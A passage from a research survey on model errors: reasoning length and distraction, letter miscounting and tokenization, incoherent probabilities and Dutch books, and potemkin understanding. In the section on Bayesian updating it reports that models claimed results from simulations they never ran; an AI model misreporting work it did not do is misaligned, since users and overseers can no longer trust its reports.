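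The evidence on longer reasoning is mixed. In GSM-NoOp, the added clause lowered o1-preview's accuracy by 15 percentage points and GPT-4o's by 32, which suggests that reasoning helps. But o1-mini also reasons at length, and its accuracy fell by 28 points. These models differ in their training as well as in how long they reason, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Gema and colleagues varied the reasoning budget within a single model, and on their counting questions the Claude models became more distracted as the budget grew.

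*Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) similarly found that models trained to reason mentioned irrelevant details in an image more often than the models they came from, and that these mentions were concentrated in wrong answers. This doesn't prove that the details caused the errors, because a model that has already settled on a wrong answer might cite a detail to justify it. But extra reasoning doesn't necessarily lead a model to discard irrelevant details, and may give it more chances to use them.

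## Does miscounting letters show a limit of the input or of the reasoning?

Language models became notorious for saying that "strawberry" contains two r's, when it contains three. A model doesn't receive the word as letters, so the mistake may come from the input, even though it looks like a failure of very simple reasoning to anyone who can spell the word.

Most models divide text into tokens by byte-pair encoding, which Sato and Sasano (2026) describe in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* Before training begins, a program splits a large collection of text into single characters, finds the pair of neighbours that occurs most often, and joins it into a new unit. It then looks for the next most common pair, which may include units it has already joined, and continues until it has enough tokens. The joins become an ordered list of rules for dividing any new text.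 With an invented list of seven rules, "strawberry" would go from ten units to three:

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| (start) | s t r a w b e r r y |
| Join s and t | st r a w b e r r y |
| Join e and r | st r a w b er r y |
| Join r and y | st r a w b er ry |
| Join a and w | st r aw b er ry |
| Join st and r | str aw b er ry |
| Join b and er | str aw ber ry |
| Join ber and ry | str aw berry |

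GPT-4's tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry", according to Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026) in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*. The software then replaces each token with an identifying number, and the network looks up the token's embedding, a list of values learned in training. The number for "berry" doesn't indicate that the token contains two r's. A model can only infer the letters from its training, as *CUTE* (2024), a test of how well models understand their own tokens, points out.

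The model has to learn the spelling of the same word many times over, because capital letters, a leading space or a bracket can change how the word divides into tokens. Rabe and colleagues list variants of "strawberry" that use 22 different tokens in total. GPT-4's vocabulary contains "apple" in 11 forms, and the model has to learn that they are spelled alike.

### Three tests

A model might miscount because the letters are missing from its input, because it never learned how its tokens are spelled, or because it counts badly even when it has the letters. The first two are data limits, one in the signal and the other in memory, while trouble with counting may be a resource limit. Three simple tests help to separate them:

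| Main cause | Ask for the spelling | Supply the letters separately | Ask for a written count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters missing from the input, but spelling known | Correct | Count improves | Count improves, since the model can write out the letters |
| Spelling unknown | Wrong | Count improves | Little change |
| Trouble counting in a single pass | Correct | Little change | Count improves |

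Many models pass the spelling test. In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) gave four models of about 7 billion parameters a few worked examples and asked them to spell single tokens of at least five letters. LLaMA3-8B spelled 94.4 percent of the tokens perfectly, while the weakest model, Amber, spelled 58.9 percent. All four were less accurate towards the end of a token. Missing knowledge of spelling is therefore a serious problem for some models and a small one for others.

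A model can spell a word correctly and still miscount its letters. *State Stream Transformer (SST)* (2025) quotes an answer in which an ordinary model spelled out S-T-R-A-W-B-E-R-R-Y correctly, wrote that it saw one R, and then concluded that there were two.

Zhang, Cao and You (2024), in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, combined the other two tests. They gave GPT-4o mini random strings of a's and b's and asked how many a's each contained. The model answered either immediately or after counting in writing. The table shows its accuracy over 1,000 strings in each condition:

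| Form of the string | 10–20 letters, immediate | 10–20 letters, written count | 30–40 letters, immediate | 30–40 letters, written count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 30.1% | 45.7% | 6.4% | 2.0% |
| Letters separated by spaces | 46.2% | 58.4% | 7.5% | 10.9% |
| Each letter in quotation marks, with commas | 50.7% | 96.8% | 7.9% | 56.1% |

Spaces helped less than quotation marks, probably because the tokenizer tends to attach a space to the letter beside it, whereas quotation marks leave each letter as its own token. On the shorter strings, isolating the letters raised accuracy by 21 percentage points and written counting raised it by 16, but the two together raised it by 67. On the longer strings, neither change helped much alone. Both the tokenization and the lack of written steps limited the model, so fixing one still left it limited by the other.

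Zhang and colleagues attribute the counting part of the problem to the fixed number of layers in a transformer. This can't fully explain the errors, because a fixed-depth circuit can count. They also accept that a model of GPT-4's size should have enough layers to count ten letters internally.

In *LLM The Genius Paradox*, Xu and Ma (2024) instead reject tokenization as the cause of miscounting. They asked nine models how often a letter occurs in each of 500 words. GPT-4o was right 82.4 percent of the time and the others between 27 and 61 percent. Splitting the words into single letters did not consistently improve accuracy, as it should have if tokenization were the cause. The models could still make sense of text split this way, because they could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance when the reviews arrived letter by letter.

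Their inference is weak because a model may also have trouble counting in one pass. If so, separating the letters may not help until it can count in writing, as happened with Zhang and colleagues' longer strings. Xu and Ma's other main result fits this explanation. When they had GPT-4o reason before answering, it solved all their counting tasks perfectly, even though the words were still divided into ordinary tokens. The model evidently had information about the spellings but needed the written steps to use it.

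Rabe and colleagues trained pairs of small models on the same text with almost the same computation, but in one model of each pair they mixed the spelling of every token into the token's embedding. In the largest pair, with about 800 million parameters, accuracy at counting a letter in a word was 12.6 percent without the spellings and 27.4 percent with them. The lack of spelling information therefore caused some of the errors, but the model with spellings still got nearly three quarters of the questions wrong, and neither model could write a word backwards.

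### Word length and SyntaxBench

Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026), in *SyntaxBench*, tested eight open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on several character-level tasks, including counting the characters in a string. Without reasoning, the models counted correctly for 97.7 percent of English words that formed a single token, but for only 46.2 percent of those that took up six or more tokens. With reasoning, the corresponding figures were 100 and 75 percent.

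This fall may partly reflect word length and rarity, because Larni and colleagues grouped the words only by number of tokens, and a word with six tokens is usually much longer and rarer than a word with one. English tokens in their tests averaged 3.2 letters, so a typical six-token word would have about 19 letters. A model may also have memorised the lengths of common words such as "terminal", one of the single-token examples.

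The better evidence comes from random strings that matched the English words in length. Tokens in these strings averaged 1.9 letters, because byte-pair encoding has few multi-letter tokens for a string like "xqfb". Across all the tasks, Larni and colleagues made 197 comparisons between English and random text. They found a statistically significant difference in 25, and random text was easier in 23 of those. If unfamiliar text were the main difficulty, random text should have been harder. After four worked examples, Qwen3.5-9B gave the correct length for 97 percent of random strings and 79 percent of English words.

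The advantage isn't universal. Most comparisons showed no significant difference, and the smallest model, Qwen3.5-2B, did worse on the length of random strings (64 percent) than on the length of English words (75.5 percent).

Larger models did better at giving the length. In the Qwen3.5 family, accuracy rose from 69.8 percent with 2 billion parameters to 88.0 with 9 billion and 95.8 with 27 billion. Reasoning had less consistent effects. With four worked examples, it raised Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy on length to 100 percent but lowered its accuracy at recognising palindromes from 95.2 to 88.6 percent.

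In the hardest task, the model received a document of 200 to 500 words and two character positions, and had to copy out the text between them. The best model succeeded 6.75 percent of the time after four worked examples, and no other model exceeded 0.5 percent. Larni and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of keeping a running count over a long document. Some models may also have had too few tokens to write out the count, as in the Tower of Hanoi dispute. The random documents averaged 3,593 characters, and writing out each character with its number would take around three tokens. That comes to nearly 11,000 tokens, more than the 8,192 allowed in reasoning mode.

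### Does CharBench contradict this?

Uzan and Pinter (2026) found in *CharBench* that tokenization had little to do with errors in counting letters. They drew 175,000 strings of 4 to 10 characters from a large text collection and asked seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, how often a given letter appeared. The models had to reply with only a number, and on average they were right 77 percent of the time.

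Uzan and Pinter then measured how strongly correct answers were associated with various properties of the question. The scale runs from −1 to 1, and a negative figure means that accuracy falls as the property increases:

| Property | Average of seven models | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Number of times the letter occurs | −0.31 | −0.34 |
| Length of the word | −0.21 | −0.10 |
| Letters per token | −0.14 | −0.08 |
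| Number of tokens | −0.05 | 0.01 |

Errors in counting letters depend mostly on how many times the letter occurs, and hardly at all on the number of tokens. An earlier study, *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024), also found that errors concentrate on letters that occur more than once, and concluded that the main difficulty is counting itself.

That conclusion doesn't necessarily follow, because the earlier study lists several possible causes. A model may fail to add up the r's in different tokens, which would be a counting problem. Or it may not have learned that "berry" contains two r's, which would be a tokenization problem. It may also default to "one" because most letters in a word appear only once. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) found this default in small Gemma and Qwen models, which overwhelmingly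 gave the same answer, usually "1". Without counting, such a model would be right whenever the letter occurs once and wrong whenever it occurs more often. The models in CharBench did tend to give numbers that were too low.

CharBench and SyntaxBench also test different things. A model needs the lengths of all three tokens in "strawberry" to give the word's length, but only the contents of "str" and "berry" to count its r's. Many CharBench questions must have depended on a single token. The samples differ too, since SyntaxBench drew on a dictionary with words as long and rare as "osphresiology", while nothing in CharBench exceeded ten characters.

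The number of tokens is also a poor measure of how well a tokenizer hides the letters. Splitting a word into more tokens makes each token shorter and easier to spell, but gives the model more pieces to combine, and these effects may cancel out. Letters per token is a more direct measure, and both benchmarks show it having an effect in the same direction, though the effect on counting in CharBench is weak.

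The association between token length and errors was stronger when Uzan and Pinter asked for a letter's position in the word. Of all the properties they examined, the length of the token containing the letter was most strongly associated with GPT-4o's errors. The two benchmarks therefore mostly agree. Long tokens obscure the number and order of their characters more than they obscure whether a particular letter is present.

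### How models learn to spell

A model can learn some spelling from tokens. Sato and Sasano trained small models on normal and altered text, then trained a separate classifier to judge from a token's embedding whether the token contained a given letter. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The classifier scored 66.7 percent with embeddings from models trained on normal text and 84 percent with embeddings from GPT-J, a larger public model.

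Meaning is one source of information, since words with related meanings often share letters. When the researchers replaced each token with a fixed random string, which kept the grammar but broke the link between spelling and meaning, the score fell to 53.8 percent.

The tokenizer's joining rules are another source of information about letters. If the tokenizer joins "e" and "r" early, a token ending in "e" will seldom come just before one beginning with "r" inside a word, because the two letters would already have joined. The model never receives the letters themselves, but it can learn which tokens rarely appear next to each other. To isolate this effect, Sato and Sasano trained a model on random letters tokenized with a controlled set of joining rules. The classifier scored 62.4 percent, although the text had no meaning. When they shuffled the tokens to remove any trace of the rules, the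 score dropped to 50.1 percent.

The classifier was correct for 80.4 percent of tokens with up to three letters, but only 62.3 percent of those with seven or more. This could be one reason long tokens cause trouble in CharBench.

Hiraoka and Inui looked for where models store knowledge of a token's letters. In three of their four models, a classifier could identify a token's first letter from the embedding over 80 percent of the time, but it did steadily worse on later letters. As the models spelled out a token, the remaining letters became identifiable in the later layers. In LLaMA3-8B, the main improvement came a little under halfway through the network.

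*Character Information in Language Models* (Acharya, Rimal and colleagues, 2026) attributes a larger role to the embedding. The study gave 16 open models, with up to 14 billion parameters, sentences that mentioned a word without asking about it. A simple classifier could often identify the word's first, last and most frequent letters from the model's representations of the word's tokens, and about 70 percent of that information was already in the embedding. This is compatible with the earlier finding because the stored information is incomplete and the r's in "strawberry" are all in the middle of the word.

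By contrast, Acharya and colleagues could not read word length from the word's tokens beyond what the letters alone would suggest, but they could read it at the point where a model was about to answer a question about length. The model seems to work out the length when asked instead of recalling it. On several other tasks, larger models had more of the information that appeared only in response to a question, but not reliably more stored information. This may help explain why larger models did better in SyntaxBench. However, the classifier detects only information in a simple form, and it can't show that the model uses that information. Datta and colleagues report that models can contain the right count and still give a wrong one.

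### The famous question and its variants

By late 2025 the leading models answered the original strawberry question correctly. Rabe and colleagues, who published screenshots from January 2026 as evidence, think developers trained the models on it. Developers may not have done so deliberately, since the question and its answer were all over the internet by then.

On November 16, 2025, Rabe and colleagues still got wrong answers from ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini by altering the questions. Misspelling "strawberry" with an extra r and adding a parenthesis was enough to make Gemini answer incorrectly. They say such examples were easy to find, but they chose them from several attempts, so the screenshots don't show how often the models failed.

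*Decoder-Hybrid-Decoder Architecture for Efficient Reasoning with Long Generation* (2025) prints a reasoning model's attempt to count the r's in the misspelled word "strawberrry". The model listed all 11 letters and found the four r's, then raised the possibility that the user had meant "strawberry". Later it spelled the word with one r too few while still giving the count after the "e" as three. Its final answer, four, was correct, but the attempt suggests that the misspelling is awkward because the familiar spelling kept interfering.

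Recent open models do well on the related task of giving a string's length. In SyntaxBench, the five models tested in reasoning mode gave the correct length for at least 96 percent of strings after seeing four worked examples. Half of the strings were random letters, so the models can't have memorised those answers. Larni and colleagues didn't test any closed models, which include the strongest models of late 2026.

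Reasoning removed GPT-4o's errors in Xu and Ma's tests, so those errors were resource-limited, even though tokenization had hidden the letters. The model had the spellings in memory, and by writing the letters out it could use them as input for the next pass. Feeding output back in this way also let a distracting detail spoil long reasoning.

### A failure of perception?

In *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), Grzankowski, Keeling, Shevlin and Street argue that miscounting the r's in "strawberry" is little evidence about a model's ability to think. They attribute the mistake to the way models take in text, and compare it to a limit of perception rather than of cognition. Misreading an eye chart without glasses, for example, isn't a mistake in reasoning.

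One could reply that a good reasoner would notice that it can't see the letters, and would say so or find a way around the problem instead of guessing confidently. GPT-4o could solve Xu and Ma's tasks by reasoning first, but it often answered without doing so. On this view, the model is at fault for answering confidently, even though the miscount itself may be excusable.

The reply has less force when the test prevents the model from responding sensibly. CharBench allowed only a number, so a model could not spell the word out or express doubt. The problem is also harder for a model to detect than blurred vision is for a person, because nothing in the model's input looks blurred and most of its training text was written by people who could see the letters. People don't normally notice the blind spot in each eye either, until somebody shows them how to find it.

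The reasoning model that worked on "strawberrry" met the objection's requirement by listing the letters before it answered. This doesn't prove that it recognised the limit, because it may have learned the useful habit of spelling words out whenever a question mentions counting letters. A harder test would be to set a task that depends on spelling without drawing attention to it, such as finding a word to fit a crossword, and see whether a model checks the letters unprompted.

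The comparison with perception also applies to only some of the mistakes. It doesn't apply to the model that wrote out S-T-R-A-W-B-E-R-R-Y and still counted two R's, because every letter was in its context.

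## Do contradictory probabilities and beliefs survive more computation?

A contradiction is easier to find than a wrong letter count because you can spot it without knowing the right answer. If a model gives a candidate a 60 percent chance of winning an election and a 60 percent chance of not winning, the two figures can't both be right, whoever wins.

Probabilities are coherent if they fit the rules of probability theory. Two of the simplest rules are that the probabilities of a claim and its negation sum to one, and that a conjunction is no likelier than either of its parts:

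$$P(A) + P(\text{not } A) = 1, \qquad P(A \text{ and } B) \le P(A).$$

A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens, and anyone with incoherent probabilities is vulnerable to one. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if a claim is true, and the model will buy or sell it at a price equal to the probability it assigns to the claim. If the model assigns 0.6 to the claim and 0.6 to its negation, it will pay $1.20 for a ticket on each. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the model loses 20 cents.

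The conjunction rule works in a similar way. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a forecaster who puts a candidate's chance of winning by at least 1 percent of the vote at 40 percent, and by at least 5 percent at 50 percent. A bettor sells the forecaster the 5 percent ticket for 50 cents and buys the 1 percent ticket for 40. Whenever the forecaster's ticket pays, the bettor's does too, so the bettor makes at least 10 cents.

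Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that a finite set of probabilities is coherent exactly when there is no Dutch book against it. The largest profit a Dutch book guarantees can therefore measure incoherence. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) divide this profit by the total stake, counting each $1 ticket as a $1 stake. The pair 0.6 and 0.6 scores 0.10, which is also how far each probability would have to fall to make the pair coherent.

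### What it costs to check

Checking the probabilities of a claim and its negation only requires adding them to see whether they sum to 1. Larger sets of claims are harder to check because every small group can be consistent while the whole set is not. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cy each vote guilty or not guilty, and a model assigns each pair a 90 percent chance of disagreeing. Any two of these probabilities are consistent with each other, but all three are not. With only two possible verdicts, at most two of the three pairs can disagree, so the probabilities can't sum to more than 2, and these sum to 2.7.

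A full check has to allow for every possible combination of true and false claims. Twenty unrelated claims have about a million combinations, and 300 have more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Some methods avoid listing them all, but Dragonevskiy (2026), drawing on earlier work, notes in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* that the general problem is NP-complete. A method that is fast in every case therefore exists only if P equals NP. Checking only groups of up to three claims takes much less computation but misses conflicts that involve more than three.

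The amount of computation needed to detect a contradiction helps to show whether it is excusable. A reasoner with limited computation could not find every conflict among 300 interrelated claims, but it can easily add the two 0.6 probabilities when both are in front of it.

However, coherence alone can take little computation. If complex claims are built from simple ones with "and", "or" and "not", a reasoner can choose one complete description of the world, give it probability 1, and never contradict itself. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 percent. Staying coherent while giving evidence its proper weight takes a lot of computation.

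### Logical induction

Strict coherence also requires probability 1 for every logical truth, including theorems that nobody has proved. A perfectly coherent reasoner could never be unsure of a distant digit of π. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes a reasoner that can be unsure of such facts and becomes coherent over time.

The reasoner works like a market. Each day it sets prices for logical claims, while a separate process gradually proves theorems. A trader exploits the reasoner if, across the outcomes consistent with the theorems proved so far, the possible value of the trader's holdings grows without limit while the possible losses stay limited. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account, gives the central requirement that no efficiently computable trader may exploit the reasoner. "Efficiently computable" can mean that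 the trader's computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of days.

This requirement allows some contradictions. The reasoner can price a claim and its negation at 0.6 each on one day, because the trader's profit is only 20 cents. It can't do the same with new claims every day, because a trader following a simple rule could then make unlimited profit. A contradiction that takes an enormous computation to find can last much longer. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can meet the requirement and that its prices become coherent in the limit. But their program is far too slow for practical use, and the theory can't be used to predict when a particular contradiction will disappear.

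An ordinary language model is not a logical inductor, since its parameters stay fixed after training and it receives no new theorems between answers. But the theory suggests a practical test of whether a strategy that needs little computation can repeatedly profit from the model's answers.

### Are larger models more coherent?

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two LLaMA-2 models about 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather in England. The models had to reply with only a number. Zhu and Griffiths combined the answers into eight sums that should equal zero, including

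$$P(A) + P(B \text{ and not } A) - P(A \text{ or } B).$$

The sums were furthest from zero when they had more plus signs than minus signs, and people's judgments show the same pattern. A pull towards 0.5 in every judgment would produce it. Suppose the coherent values are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, so that the first two minus the third equals zero. If a reasoner reports 80 percent of each value plus 0.1, the sum becomes 0.34 + 0.26 − 0.50 = 0.10. Checking claims against their negations would not reveal this, because those pairs would still sum to one. The larger LLaMA model and GPT-4 were closer to coherence than the smaller models in their families, but no model was fully coherent.

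Contradictions also occur without probabilities. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, asked 12 models to compare pairs of items by date or location. If a model puts A before B, B before C and C before A, no timeline fits its answers. The researchers estimated how many answers they would have to reverse to make a timeline possible, as a percentage of the maximum. These are some of the results for three sets of 20 items:

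| Model | Art | Ancient | Recent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.2% | 13.7% | 1.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.4% | 18.5% | 4.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.7% | 9.5% | 1.1% |
| o1-mini | 21.9% | 36.8% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.9% | 25.9% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 21.2% | 57.1% | 63.0% |

Larger models did not reliably contradict themselves less. Llama-3-8B contradicted itself less than a DeepSeek model with 16 billion parameters on all three sets, and less than Qwen3-235B on two of them. A model that always answered "before" would have a contradiction rate of 100 percent, so the highest rates may reflect a habit of giving the same answer more than confusion about the order of events.

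Dragonevskiy also found that coherence did not improve steadily with size in three Qwen2.5 models that answered without reasoning. Each model answered questions about the same claims in two formats, Russian with yes or no answers and English with true or false answers. A trader could buy a claim in one format and sell it in the other for an average guaranteed profit of 0.151 with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 0.021 with the 3-billion model and 0.064 with the 7-billion model. The largest model was almost perfectly coherent about capital cities, but not about mountain heights or river lengths.

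Within a single format, median incoherence was close to zero in the two larger models. But those models were also almost certain of nearly every answer, and a model can pass many coherence checks simply by being certain.

### Does asking again help?

Andrews and Sarkar gave 15 models the last 60 daily returns of a stock and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in various ranges. They asked each of the 14 questions in a separate session. The guaranteed profit from betting against a model's answers ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. For a claim and its negation, these profits correspond to giving both a probability of 0.502 and giving both 0.70.

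Averaging five answers to each question made GPT-OSS-120B only slightly more coherent, because it gave the same answer all five times to 95 percent of them. Its contradictions were mostly bias, which averaging can't remove. Irrelevant remarks could make the contradictions much worse, especially when the user mentioned a gut feeling of about 70 percent or said they felt optimistic.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested whether seven recent models agreed with themselves when they broke a question into cases. One item asks whether a textile plant will close, based on reports from newspapers that may be careful or careless. If one newspaper has a 25.8 percent chance of being careful, and the chance of closure is 11.4 percent if it is careful and 37.4 percent if it is careless, then the overall chance of closure has to be

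$$0.258 \times 0.114 + 0.742 \times 0.374 = 0.307.$$

Potash asked for each of these probabilities separately and compared the model's direct answer with the one calculated from the parts. The average gap was 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had larger gaps, of about the same average size. When Potash reworded the questions, GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero, so averaging across wordings should reduce them. Gemini's gaps also varied, but part of the gap remained across wordings, and averaging would not remove that part.

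Yuan and colleagues found a larger benefit from repetition. Averaging ten runs of a GPT-5.1 forecaster with web search reduced two measures of inconsistency by 42 and 53 percent. Some of the benefit may have come from different runs finding different evidence.

### Does longer reasoning help?

The reasoning model o1-mini often contradicted itself when Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They asked about future events in separate sessions and checked the answers against ten rules. They counted a contradiction if it was at least as bad as giving a probability of 0.5 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation. On questions from prediction markets, o1-mini failed the negation check 58 percent of the time. It failed almost as often, 56 percent of the time, when the second question only paraphrased the first. Many of the negation failures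 may therefore have come from unstable answers rather than difficulty with negation.

Lin and colleagues' results are mixed. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model developed from the same base as DeepSeek-V3, contradicted itself at most about half as often as V3 on the three date sets in the table. The two models scored the same on the positions of American cities and states. OpenAI's o1-mini did worse than GPT-4o on the dates but made fewer mistakes about a family tree (9 percent against 14). A small Llama model retrained on R1's reasoning also did worse on the dates than the ordinary Llama-3-8B, but much better on the east-west positions of cities (38 percent against 82). These models differ in training as well as in how much they reason, so the comparisons can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

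Potash found no link between coherence and the length of reasoning. The two most coherent models used about 400 to 500 reasoning tokens per answer, while DeepSeek V4-Pro used 16,900 and came third. Each model's answers were also no more coherent on the wordings where it reasoned for longer. However, the models determined these lengths themselves, and in Gema and colleagues' logic puzzles, natural length was a misleading guide to the effect of longer reasoning.

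Switching reasoning on and off in the same model provides better evidence. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented worlds in which a model had to identify a protein from the results of experiments. The prompt gave all the necessary probabilities, so there was one correct way to update them after each result. Without reasoning, the models soon drifted far from the correct probabilities, but three open models stayed very close to them when reasoning was on.

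In a harder version that required simulation, reasoning alone was not enough, and models reported the results of simulations they had never run. Gemini 2.5 Pro got close to the correct probabilities once it could run Python code, so these errors were clearly resource-limited. However, the models were failing to update correctly, which is not quite the same as contradicting an earlier answer.

### Asking related questions together

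Asking related questions together was the most effective remedy for contradictions in these studies, and it needs little extra computation. Filbry and colleagues tested three models on 30 sets of related forecasting questions. When they asked each question in a separate chat, they could usually build a Dutch book against more than half of the sets. When they asked all the questions in a set in one conversation, they could do so for 10 percent of the sets with Gemini 2.5 Pro and for one set in 30 with Gemma 4. Andrews and Sarkar found that putting all 14 stock questions in one prompt removed nearly all of GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence.

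Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules but have no set of beliefs that carries over between conversations. Consistent answers within one conversation are weak evidence of a settled belief, because a model that has already answered 0.6 can subtract it from 1 to get the second answer, even if the 0.6 was a guess.

This also changes which contradictions are easy to avoid. Adding the two probabilities is trivial only for someone who has both. A model in a fresh chat can't see its earlier answer, so its answers can be consistent only if it works out both probabilities from the same knowledge in the same way.

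### Contradictions that training rewards

Dragonevskiy argues that some contradictions would remain in a perfect predictor with unlimited computation. Suppose half of the training text comes from an author who asserts a claim and half from one who denies it. The first author writes in style A 80 percent of the time and style B 20 percent, and the second does the reverse. Given a question in style A, the best prediction is an 80 percent chance that the text will assert the claim. In style B, it is 20 percent. If a user treats these predictions as beliefs about the claim, a trader can buy a bet on it at 0.2 in style B and sell it at 0.8 in style A. A larger model would imitate the two authors more accurately, but this would not remove the contradiction.

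Dragonevskiy's remedy is to train the model against a trader who looks for small Dutch books. The paper also uses this idea to define understanding. A model understands a set of terms to a given degree if no trader who combines at most k related claims can guarantee a profit above a set limit. Because k is fixed, checking this takes much less computation than checking full coherence. But "understanding" is too strong a word for it, since a model can meet the standard with beliefs that are entirely false.

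The training reduced a small Qwen model's median incoherence between claims and their negations from 0.237 to 0.0015, and its factual accuracy was slightly higher than that of a model trained only on the facts. The trained model still answered in a single pass through a network of essentially the same size, so a shortage of computation had not forced the original model to contradict itself.

### Consistent and still wrong

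Dragonevskiy's first training runs taught the model some facts and penalised incoherence. Only the later, successful runs scored the probabilities in the trader's bets against the truth. Two of the first four runs went wrong. Probing showed that models could become coherent by answering 0.5 to everything, or by holding extreme beliefs that agreed with each other but not with reality. Lin and colleagues imagine an equally useless model that consistently places every country at the North Pole.

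Removing a contradiction from a set of forecasts guarantees a small gain in the set's overall accuracy. The Brier score measures forecasting error as the squared gap between a probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If a model gives both a claim and its negation a probability of 0.6, changing both to 0.5 lowers the total error from 0.52 to 0.50, whichever is true. But an individual forecast can get worse, because the correction doesn't show which number was further off.

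Yuan and colleagues compared several ways of reconciling forecasts and measured accuracy on the original questions only. Negative numbers are improvements:

| Method | Brier score | Probabilities that should sum to one | Probabilities in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average ten runs | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Move to the nearest coherent set | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Use a language model without special training | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |
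| Train a model to compare the forecasts and their reasoning | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |

Neither of the two methods that removed every contradiction helped accuracy as much as averaging did, and one of them reduced it. The trained model did best, but its improvement in Brier score fell to 2.7 percent when it was given only the forecasts, without the reasoning behind them. Paleka and colleagues also used extra computation to answer related questions, then used the answers to correct a forecaster. The forecaster became more consistent on the rules used for the correction, but it did not reliably become more consistent on other rules or more accurate.

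Contradictions are still a useful warning sign. In Potash's tests, every model's direct answers were at least twice as far from the truth, on average, when they clearly conflicted with its answers about the parts. Which answer was more accurate in these conflicts depended on the model. The figure calculated from the parts was closer to the truth than the direct answer 64 percent of the time for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but 28 percent of the time for Claude Haiku 5.5.

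## If more computation does not help, are the model's representations at fault?

Some errors survive longer reasoning, repeated sampling, smaller steps and a larger network. It is tempting to conclude that a model that makes them has no proper grasp of the concept involved. The argument goes like this:

1. If a model represented a concept correctly, enough computation would let it apply the concept correctly.
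2. The model misapplies the concept however much computation it gets.
3. Therefore the model lacks the concept or represents it wrongly.

The argument is valid, but both premises are doubtful. An experimenter can test only some kinds and amounts of computation, so the evidence can never fully support "however much". And even if a model represents the concept correctly, its behaviour may still be wrong. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of someone who navigates with an accurate map of Toronto but lines it up backwards against the compass. This person will reliably go wrong, and more time with the map won't help, because they are using it incorrectly.

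People also make mistakes about things they know. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, they readily answer "two", without noticing that the ark was Noah's. Grzankowski and colleagues use this example when discussing a similar argument, that a model lacks an ability because it fails some tasks the ability should cover. They accept such failures only as a reason to be less confident that the model has the ability, and only if no other explanation is equally good.

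### Other explanations for a persistent error

There are usually several other explanations to rule out. In each row of this table, the explanation becomes unlikely if the suggested change makes no difference:

| Explanation | Example | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks a fact | It doesn't know when a railway station opened | Put the fact in the prompt |
| The input hides something | Tokens conceal the letters of a word | Supply the same information in a clearer form |
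| Training left a habit | It favours answers that are common in text | Vary how common the right answer is, at the same difficulty |
| The model reads the task differently | It assumes that Oliver's small kiwis don't count | State the intended reading |
| The prompt doesn't bring out the ability | It answers at once instead of searching its memory | Try worked examples, other formats or light further training |
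| The experimenter added the wrong resource | A thousand votes on a question that needs a longer pass | Vary each resource separately, then together |

A trained habit can look much like a missing concept. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 counted the letters in a list. It was right 97 percent of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17 percent when it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in text. A list of 29 letters is no harder to count, so a shortage of computation can't explain the gap. The 97 percent may also overstate the model's ability to count, since it could score well by answering "30" for any list of about that length. GPT-4 showed the same habit with a simple cipher, decoding 51 percent of messages that were likely sentences but only 13 percent of those that were unlikely strings of words.

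Failed elicitation is harder to rule out, because there is always another prompt to try. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that telling reasoning models to think step by step slightly improved their recall of facts. GPT-OSS-20B gained 1.1 percentage points on one set of quiz questions and 1.3 on another. So the models had not been recalling as well as they could, but gains this small would explain few errors.

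Reasoning can also recover facts that a model has stored but can't immediately produce. According to *Thinking to Recall* (2026), this accounts for most of the benefit of reasoning on simple factual questions, which don't need to be broken into steps. One explanation the paper tests is that writing down related facts makes the right one easier to retrieve. A wrong date given without reasoning is therefore weak evidence that the model never learned the date.

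### Correct definitions, wrong examples

Some researchers look for defective concepts by comparing what a model can explain with what it can do. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe how GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote a verse that didn't follow it, and then correctly judged that the verse didn't rhyme. They call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that hid the absence of real ones.

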